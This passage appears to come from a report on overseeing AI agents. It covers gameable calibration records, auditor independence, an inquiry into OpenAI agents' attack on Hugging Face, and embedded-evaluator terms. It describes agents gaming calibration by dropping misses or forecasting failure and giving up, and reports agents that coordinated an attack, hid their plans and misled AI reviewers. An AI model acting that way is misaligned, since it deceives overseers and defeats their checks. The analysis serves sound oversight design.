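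In AIMS, which an IETF working group is developing, an authorisation server issues permissions, so they have a separate writer. AIMS also requires tamper-evident audit records of what agents do. But Zhao points out that the minimum fields for those records include the action requested and not details such as an email's recipient, so a firm could meet the minimum and still be unable to show that it had followed P-7. Zhao recommends adding those details and requiring each firm to name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and to compare that writer's record with the agent's regularly.

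## Calibration records: who chooses, resolves and scores the forecasts

An agent can report what it did and how likely its work is to succeed. To decide whether to trust that probability, people look at a calibration record, which compares the agent's past probabilities with what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

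A firm might use the record to decide when a person should check an agent's bug fixes. If a bad fix costs $1,000 and a check that always catches it costs $300, checking saves money only when the chance of failure is above 30%. Suppose the agent gives a fix an 80% chance of working. If the agent is calibrated, the expected loss without a check is $200, so the firm should skip the check. If only 60% of such fixes work, the expected loss is $400, and skipping the check loses the firm an average of $100 per fix.

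The usual summary of such a record is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, the baseline given in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system. A forecaster who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026).

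### Four jobs, and four ways to a perfect record

Someone has to choose the questions, fix each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, resolve the questions (decide what happened) and compute the score. Anyone who controls even one of these jobs can make a bad forecaster look calibrated. Suppose an agent makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and 60 come true. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28, and it would have got a better (lower) score, 0.25, by always answering 50%.

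| Job under the agent's or developer's control | Interference | What the record then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Leave out 25 of the 40 misses | 60 of 75 came true, exactly 80% |
| Fixing the forecasts in time | Change every 80% to 60% afterwards | 60 of 100 came true, exactly 60% |
| Resolving the questions | Count 20 of the misses as successes | 80 of 100 came true, exactly 80% |
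| Computing the score | Pool these with 100 forecasts of 40%, of which 60 also came true | Average forecast 60%, and 60% came true |

The Brier score does not correct for missing questions. Removing 25 misses improves it from 0.28 to 0.16 (lower is better), even though every remaining entry is true. A developer can cause this without dishonesty by dropping tasks on which the agent crashed or ran out of time, since the agent would probably have failed those tasks. Selective publication of benchmark scores has a similar effect, but here the selection happens within a single result.

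Some questions turn out to be unanswerable as written. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems. It had no stake in how the outside entrants scored, though it ran some of the bots itself. If a developer had the same power over its own agent's questions, it could produce the first row of the table by annulling 25 misses.

### Calibrated and uninformative

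A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on a complete record and still not know much. If 60 of 200 software changes contain a serious bug, a reviewer who gives every change a 30% chance of having one is perfectly calibrated. So is a reviewer who gives 50 of the changes a 90% chance and the other 150 a 10% chance, if 45 of the first group and 15 of the second have serious bugs. Only the second reviewer's forecasts help anyone decide which changes to inspect.

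The Brier score distinguishes the two reviewers, at 0.21 for the first and 0.09 for the second. It is the sum of two parts, each averaged over the forecasts. The calibration part is the squared gap between the stated probability and *f*, the actual frequency among forecasts with that stated probability. The refinement part is *f*(1 − *f*), which is small when a forecaster sorts events into groups in which they nearly always or almost never happen. Both reviewers have a calibration part of zero, so their scores differ only in refinement. The agent with 60 successes at 80% confidence has 0.04 for calibration and 0.24 for refinement.

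Easy questions can make refinement look good too. An agent that succeeds at 98% of its routine tasks can forecast a 98% chance of success every time and get a Brier score of about 0.02, much better than the second reviewer's, even if it can't tell hard tasks from easy ones. Brier scores are therefore comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions or someone has adjusted for difficulty.

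### How to pass while knowing nothing

The statistician Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated too, so calibration is weaker evidence of knowledge than it would be if ignorant forecasters usually failed the test.

They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes, such as whether it rains each day. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can always lose, because the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. A forecaster who randomises can get the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies as close together as they like. One simple method uses the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and counts "40%" as right if it rains on 35% to 45% of the days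 with that forecast:

1. Keep a tally, for each of the eleven forecasts, of how often it has rained after that forecast.
2. If any forecast is currently right, or has never come up, use it.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbours where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because it can't rain too seldom after a forecast of 0% or too often after a forecast of 100%.
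4. Choose between the two at random, giving less weight to the one with the larger error.

Suppose it has rained on 11 of the 20 days with a forecast of 40%, and on 7 of the 20 days with a forecast of 50%. The border between the two ranges is 45%, or 9 rainy days out of 20, so the first tally is 2 days over and the second is 2 days under. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50% for the next day. If it rains, the first tally's error grows by 0.55 if the coin picked 40%, and the second tally's error shrinks by 0.55 if it picked 50%. If it stays dry, the first error shrinks by 0.45 with a forecast of 40%, and the second grows by 0.45 with a forecast of 50%. In either case, the expected change in the combined error is zero, and the errors grow much more slowly than the number of days. After 10,000 days, the average error beyond the permitted 5 points is at most about 3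 percentage points in expectation.

The method requires no knowledge of meteorology, but it works only if the record is long, the forecaster learns each outcome promptly, and the outcomes do not depend on that day's coin toss. An expert and an ignorant forecaster who uses the method would both almost certainly pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is close to 1.

Developers of forecasting systems seldom need elaborate methods to achieve good calibration. They routinely adjust a model's raw probabilities to fit its past results, which makes the probabilities more useful to people who act on them. But good calibration after such an adjustment mainly shows that the adjustment worked.

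### Harder tests and bigger penalties

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, consider tests that seldom reject a forecaster who knows the true process. Such a test is manipulable if an ignorant forecaster can choose forecasts at random so that, whatever happens, the test is unlikely to reject them. Several researchers, including Olszewski and Sandroni in an earlier paper, established that such tests are manipulable if they use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, which are all that a calibration record contains.

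Combining tests does not help much. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the tests in advance can pass a whole infinite list of calibration tests at once, even all those that a computer could carry out. (In that last case no computer could produce the forecasts.)

Penalties don't screen out ignorant forecasters either. Suppose a client pays the forecaster 1 unit and charges 20 if the test rejects the forecasts. An expert who fails 1% of the time expects to gain 0.8 units. An ignorant forecaster who manipulates the test well enough to fail equally rarely expects the same gain, so any penalty large enough to deter the ignorant forecaster would also deter the expert. The penalties for false safety passes worked differently because they relied on the assumption that a check could tell a false pass from a true one.

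Olszewski and Sandroni did construct a test that nobody can manipulate in this sense. The forecaster must submit a complete theory before any data arrive, giving a probability for every possible history, including histories that never happen. However the forecaster randomizes among theories, there are some histories on which it will fail. But if the client can list a finite number of processes that might be at work, an ignorant forecaster can still pass with high probability under every one of them. The test is more useful as proof that the theorem has limits than as a practical tool for auditors.

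These results assume that the forecaster knows the test, can randomise, and faces outcomes that could follow any pattern. An auditor can try to change these conditions.

### Comparing forecasters

With two forecasters, the auditor can test each one on the cases where the two gave a particular pair of forecasts. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes this test, which Feinberg and Stewart call cross-calibration. For 50 of the 200 software changes, the first reviewer gave a 30% chance of a bug and the second gave 90%. Bugs turned up in 45 of those 50, so the first reviewer fails the test even though their overall record was perfect.

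Feinberg and Stewart proved that in a test comparing several forecasters, one who knows the true process always passes, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside an expert can pass only for a set of processes that is topologically small, though not necessarily improbable. The result requires an infinitely long record and at least one real expert. If all the forecasters are ignorant, the comparison may expose none of them. The forecasters must also work without seeing each other's answers, because anyone who copies the expert will pass too.

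Another solution is to restrict the possible outcomes, and *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) lists several results of this kind. If everyone agrees that a machine fails with the same fixed probability each time, an auditor can ask the forecaster to name that probability before the first trial, so that the forecaster can't learn it from the early trials. After 10,000 trials, the observed frequency will almost certainly be within 2 percentage points of the true probability. A forecaster who named a number at random would have only about a 4% chance of coming that close. This test works only if the probability is fixed, which is doubtful for an agent whose tasks, tools and model keep changing.

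The auditor can also drop the pass mark and use a score that rewards informative forecasts. The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. For someone who believes 70% and reports *q*, the expected score is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²

The expected score is lowest when *q* is 0.7. An ignorant forecaster who uses a coin can push the calibration part of the score towards zero, but this method doesn't separate rainy days from dry ones, so the refinement part stays poor unless the weather is easy to predict. Using a proper score assumes that forecasters want a good average. If only first place counts, an exaggerated forecast that might win can be a better choice than an honest one.

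### Forecasts that the forecaster can make true

Proper scores also assume that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds this assumption stated in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, though most later work leaves it unstated. An agent that forecasts its own success violates the assumption because the work it then does affects the outcome.

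Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing each task if it tries. If it forecasts 70% and tries, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it forecasts 0% and gives up, its score is a perfect 0. After giving up on 100 tasks this way, it would have a flawless calibration record and no finished work. Timestamps and an outside resolver would not reveal the problem, because every forecast was early, honest and correct.

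The remedy in this case is to reward success as well. If completing a task is worth *V* points on the Brier scale, an agent with a chance *p* of success expects *pV* − *p*(1 − *p*) from trying and nothing from giving up. Trying is better whenever *V* exceeds 1 − *p*, so *V* = 1 is enough for every task the agent has any chance of completing. This matters most when developers use the score in training. An agent whose owners only look at the score afterwards has no comparable pressure to fail on purpose.

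Forecasts can also change events by influencing the people who read them. Researchers call such forecasts performative, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2020. Suppose an AI system predicts whether a software project will finish on time. High forecasts encourage the staff and low ones make them lose interest, so the chance of finishing on time is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast.

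| Forecast | Chance of finishing on time | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.23 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only the forecast of 50% is still accurate after the staff have read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point. The 50% forecast also gets the worst score in the table. The system scores better by forecasting 100% when the true chance will be 80%, or 0% when it will be 20%, because making the outcome more certain raises the score more than the inaccuracy lowers it. A calibration check over many projects would reveal this, because only 80% of the projects forecast at 100% would finish on time.

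Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence is bounded, one can design a scoring rule whose best forecast is as close as one likes to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probability it brings about. No such rule exists for questions with more than two possible outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan (2022) similarly finds that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation in a model that includes audits, but that another simple class of rules deters it.

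A forecast at a fixed point is accurate, but the result may still be poor. An agent that forecasts a 0% chance of success and gives up is at a fixed point, and so is one that forecasts 70% and tries. Even with a better scoring rule, an auditor has to check how much work gets done.

Cutting off the influence is often simpler. The project's managers could seal the forecast until the deadline has passed, but then nobody could act on it. They could also ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of finishing with two extra engineers and the chance without them. Only one condition will occur, so only one of the forecasts can be scored. AI systems may also be worse at such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before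 the post appeared in November 2026.

### Records that outsiders keep

Third parties now keep long public records of AI systems' forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and software generates the other half from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics.

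The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the firm Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 41% of the time. The gap is therefore not evidence of a difference, but it does not prove equality either. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

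The comparison between superforecasters and AI systems depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and AI systems have answered other questions since. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and make updates. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer. But the institute concedes that the extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it has planned a new round.

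Good Judgment also raises the problem of copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what copying alone would score. Dominus is a pseudonym, and nobody seems to have checked the figures independently. The benchmark's index runs from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% scores 50.

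| Forecaster, on market questions | Index in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Most of the apparent skill on these questions is therefore already reflected in the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. About half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left forecasters little room to show skill on them.

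Dominus found a fault in the index as well. The institute rescales the index as new questions resolve, so the superforecasters' published figure fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026 even though their forecasts had not changed. An outsider could discover all this because the institute publishes its code and data. If a developer had kept the record privately, readers would have seen only the final figure.

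The benchmark also requires each entry to cover at least 95% of the questions, and the software assigns a 50% forecast to any question left out. In the example of 100 predictions, an agent could leave out at most five. Even if it managed to pick five that would have been wrong, its Brier score would improve only from 0.28 to 0.26.

Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters who answer the same questions at nearly the same time, so it doesn't rely on the old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, these margins mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals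 did in that quarter, and only about 0.3% less in summer 2026.

In the spring tournament, Metaculus chose the bots for the team by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so the luck that got a bot selected did not count in the comparison. It also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. However, one rule slightly favours the bots. The software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so the bots avoid the penalty for their worst answers.

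Other successes are harder to evaluate. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and that a developer at the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi. The developer has no say in how Kalshi settles bets, but this return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and the best returns among so many traders will reflect a lot of luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, calls recent tournament successes "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head competitions.

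### What developers report

Developers' own reports usually leave more of the four jobs with the developer. The developers of AIA Forecaster tested it on an existing ForecastBench set of 498 questions, which they had not chosen. They also built their own set of 322 questions from markets, leaving out sports, weather and other miscellaneous topics. They disclosed these exclusions, but a score on that set does not measure how well the system forecasts the excluded topics. The ForecastBench questions had already resolved by the time the system answered them, so its web searches could reveal the answers. The developers detected such leaks in 1.65% of search results.

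| Job | AIA Forecaster's test on the 498 questions | ForecastBench | Metaculus tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Institute | Institute | Metaculus |
| Fixing the forecasts in time | Developer, after the outcomes | Institute, before the outcomes | Metaculus, before the outcomes |
| Resolving the questions | Markets and databases | Markets and databases | Metaculus |
| Computing the score | Developer | Institute, with public code | Metaculus |

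A developer that charts its model's confidence against its accuracy on an in-house test does all four jobs itself. The chart may well be accurate, and it may cover something no public record does, such as how often the model's code works when the model is 90% sure of it. ForecastBench can't fill that gap, because a system that forecasts elections well may still be badly overconfident about its own bug fixes. The drop on conditional questions shows that skill does not always carry over even from one kind of forecast to another. A customer who wants to rely on an agent's confidence in its own work needs an independent record of that work.

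### The least that an independent record needs

For the firm with the bug-fixing agent, such a record would not be expensive. It takes four things:

1. **A question register.** The firm's ticket system, which the agent can't edit, lists every bug before the agent sees it, along with what will count as a successful fix and by when. Crashes and abandoned attempts stay on the list.
2. **Timestamps.** The agent's probability goes to an outside party before the work begins, or before anyone tests the fix, depending on which forecast the firm wants to use.
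3. **An outside resolver.** Someone who works for neither the agent's developer nor the team that runs it decides whether the bug has gone, preferably without seeing the forecast.
4. **Reproducible scoring.** The firm publishes or hands over every forecast and outcome with the scoring code, so that others can recompute the result, choose different groupings and compare the agent with someone who always quotes the base rate.

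The register also needs a rule for missing forecasts. ForecastBench treats them as forecasts of 50%, which is reasonable. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, and a calibrated forecaster never expects to do worse than that by answering. An overconfident agent might score better by not answering, so the firm should also set a minimum share of questions that the agent must answer.

The record must also be long enough to distinguish overconfidence from bad luck. If an agent gives 25 fixes an 80% chance each and only 16 work, bad luck could plausibly explain the shortfall. It almost certainly can't if only 60 out of 100 such fixes work. Because this agent influences the outcomes it forecasts, the firm should report how many bugs the agent fixed as well as how accurately it predicted which fixes would work.

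## Independence of the auditor: appointment, pay, access and publication

An outside auditor who checks whether an agent's bug fixes worked can still depend on the agent's developer. The developer may have chosen the auditor, pay their fee, decide which files they see, have the right to cut passages from their report, or be their most likely source of future work. An auditor can be free of one of these ties and bound by the other four, so calling them "independent" means little without saying which ties they are free of.

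Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, identify another form of dependence, on whoever supplies the evaluator's infrastructure. They distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from control of its infrastructure, such as computing power, data, funding and access to models. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, for example, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but no published record shows it running a model. Among twelve African evaluation projects, those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Part of that result follows from the definition, because Adan and colleagues treat the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence. The practical concern remains, however, because a company that gives an evaluator free computing credits can stop giving them.

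### An unpaid auditor and a paid one

Suppose a company has 1,000 incident files, 40 of which record a violation. One auditor takes no fee but sees only 100 files that the company picked. Another charges a large fee, can open any file, and draws 100 at random.

If the company picks files without violations, even an honest, unpaid auditor will write a clean report. That report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence. A random draw of 100 files would contain four violations on average and none only about 1.3% of the time. If a paid auditor checks a random draw and the fee doesn't affect their judgement, a clean report has a ratio of about 74, assuming that a company with no violations always gets one. If the fee leads the auditor to excuse half of the violations they find, they report none about 13% of the time, and the ratio is still about 8. If they excuse nine in ten, it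 falls to about 1.5.

In this example, moderate bias does less damage than poor access. But the paid auditor's advantage shrinks if the company can hire several auditors and withhold the reports it dislikes. An auditor who refuses a fee may still not control the terms of the evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies control those terms both when they pay for an evaluation and when they merely agree to one.

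### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on appointment and pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them, selected at random, kept the old system. The rest got a new one:

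1. A random draw decided which auditor went to which factory.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the auditor's measurements. These repeats are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, and many of their readings fell just below it. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if the auditors never failed a compliant factory, they passed 52 of every 59 violators, so *m*, the share of failures turned into passes, was at least 0.88. A clean audit raised the probability that a factory complied from 41% to at most 44%.

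Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories also polluted less, presumably because a lenient auditor had previously been cheaper than cleaner equipment. A separate survey at the end found that their emissions had dropped by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the factories with the highest readings.

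The experiment can't show which change improved the audits, because the factories got them all together. Random assignment keeps an auditor from losing a client by reporting bad news, central payment keeps the factory from controlling the fee, and back-checks make a false reading risky. Any one of these might have been enough, or none might have worked without the others. The bonus for accuracy started in the second year at every factory in the new system, so its effect can't be separated from that of the auditors' growing experience. The central fund also paid more than factories usually had, which may have helped because a careful audit costs more than an invented one.

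Access and publication were the same in both groups. All the auditors could enter the factory and put a probe in the chimney, and all reported to a regulator that could punish the factory. An AI auditor may have neither comparable access nor such a regulator to report to. Back-checks also need a measurement that gives much the same result when repeated, which is easier to get for smoke than for a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer.

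### Bias in honest auditors

Many of the false readings in Gujarat were probably deliberate, but auditors who mean to be honest can also lean towards whoever hired them. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe experiments in which students played the auditor for either the buyer or the seller of a company. All the students read the same information, then privately estimated the company's value, with a reward for coming close to the figure of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors.

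The researchers found a similar bias among professionals. They asked 139 auditors at a large accounting firm to judge ambiguous cases, telling some to imagine that the company had hired them and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. Nobody in either experiment stood to lose a client, so the bias could be stronger in practice, though the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputations might restrain auditors.

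The bias seems to arise largely while people read the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave people the file of a road accident lawsuit and offered a bonus for predicting the judge's award. When participants knew from the start which side they represented, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it only after reading the file, the gap was about $6,900.

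An AI auditor can use this finding by having people grade transcripts without knowing whose model wrote them. The finding is harder to apply to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with some of the access its staff have. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two experts who worry about the independence of such evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to join the staff for drinks on Fridays and become reluctant to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because even a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. An auditor who avoids getting close to the staff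 may therefore not learn where to look.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR led the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and its policy is to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry, according to The Indian Express. It invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, let them study the agents' logs only in its own offices, and limited them to the week of the attack, although the whole incident had lasted two months.

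OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over that time, and that they didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. A seventh day might have changed their view further.

OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts. Even if all three researchers were there every day, each would have had to read over 55 a day to read them all. The researchers handed much of the reading to AI agents based on models similar to the ones under investigation. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the reasoning of OpenAI's agents often swayed these AI analysts, and that the "dominant thing was it was very credulous". The private vocabulary of OpenAI's agents, such as "ResetNexus", also confused the analysts. According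 to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

The researchers were therefore independent of OpenAI in their pay and employment, but much less so in their material and tools. The shared AI tools alone would lower the inquiry's grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. A team that has to rely on such tools can still check them by comparing a random sample of the AI's summaries with their transcripts. If it checks 60 summaries and finds no serious errors, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the summaries contain one.

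The inquiry was useful despite its limits. METR's 91-page report was the most detailed account of the attack, and it showed how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to hide them. OpenAI had no legal duty to let the researchers in, and it supported the report's publication. But for the weeks METR's report did not cover, readers have only OpenAI's own 38-page account. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks the part METR could not cover, in which agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure, is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

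The investigators also have to consider whether companies will invite them back. The Indian Express found a footnote in their report where they say that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". A policy on fees cannot remove that dependence, though the footnote doesn't show that they softened anything.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". OpenAI had already tried a small version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public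 got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

OpenAI agreed different terms with each of the four assessors it announced in November. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's terms appear in its own posts, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms also appear in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

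| | Monitoring review | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks | Six weeks | Four months |
| Evaluators | Two, accompanied on site | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Six |
| Material | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A few models, selected evaluations, many transcripts | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Kept from the public | Everything but a summary, which OpenAI could redact | Redacted passages and all results on internal-only models | Redacted passages and some of what employees say |
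| Can the evaluators disclose the gaps? | Not without OpenAI's agreement | Yes, if they affected the conclusions | Yes |

The last row matters because, if evaluators cannot disclose what a company removed, readers may be unable to tell a report with a damaging passage cut out from one that never had such a passage. With that disclosure, readers know something is missing and can treat the claim it concerned as undecidable. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

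Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish each request and the answer. It has editorial control of its report, and the full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This helps a board member who distrusts OpenAI's managers considerably, but not the public, because the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. The ban on results about internal-only models is the more serious restriction, since the July attack came from internal testing.

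Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI will readily confirm remarks that help it, so the rule mainly affects remarks that don't. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers can learn from that refusal, much as buyers can learn from a seller's silence when they know the seller has a test result.

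The remaining two assessors have very different arrangements. METR will set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI concedes that the work will be narrower than METR proposed in October. Goodfire's findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of the firm's independence, but few auditors ever have to weigh a critical finding against an offer like that.

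By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the agreement. But because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the pilot's limits, they know while the pilot is still running that a favourable report from Apollo might cover little.

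Anthropic's arrangements were less settled. It named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture had announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers, so it would have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if the evaluation were unpaid. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

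### What evaluators want

In September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks for five things:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations and lets them say where their conclusions differ.
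3. Evaluators publish their methods, access and terms. Redactions are temporary and only protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies do not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that survives them.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Transluce's unpaid pilot meets the main financial terms of the first condition, but Accenture's partnership with Anthropic looks like the kind of business that condition rules out. OpenAI, with four organisations, comes closest to meeting the second. The fifth condition is the furthest from being met. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's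 internal Slack messages.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for wanting so much access. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier, and some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Many risks also depend on company procedures that questioning a finished model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every system and how staff respond to an alarm.

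Evaluators have a stake in these demands, because wider access and guaranteed funding would benefit many of the people who signed. That is a reason to judge each condition on the arguments for it rather than on the number of signatures. The signatories are also in a weak position to insist, because a company can choose a more accommodating evaluator if one declines. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter on 18 September, and eight weeks later his organisation accepted a pilot that falls well short of its demands. Transluce may have been right to accept, since a limited assessment can be better than none and the two sides plan a broader one in 2027.

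Apollo Research therefore asks for less than the full list. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Apollo also bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. An evaluator can enforce these rules by refusing to work without them, but they don't let it see more.

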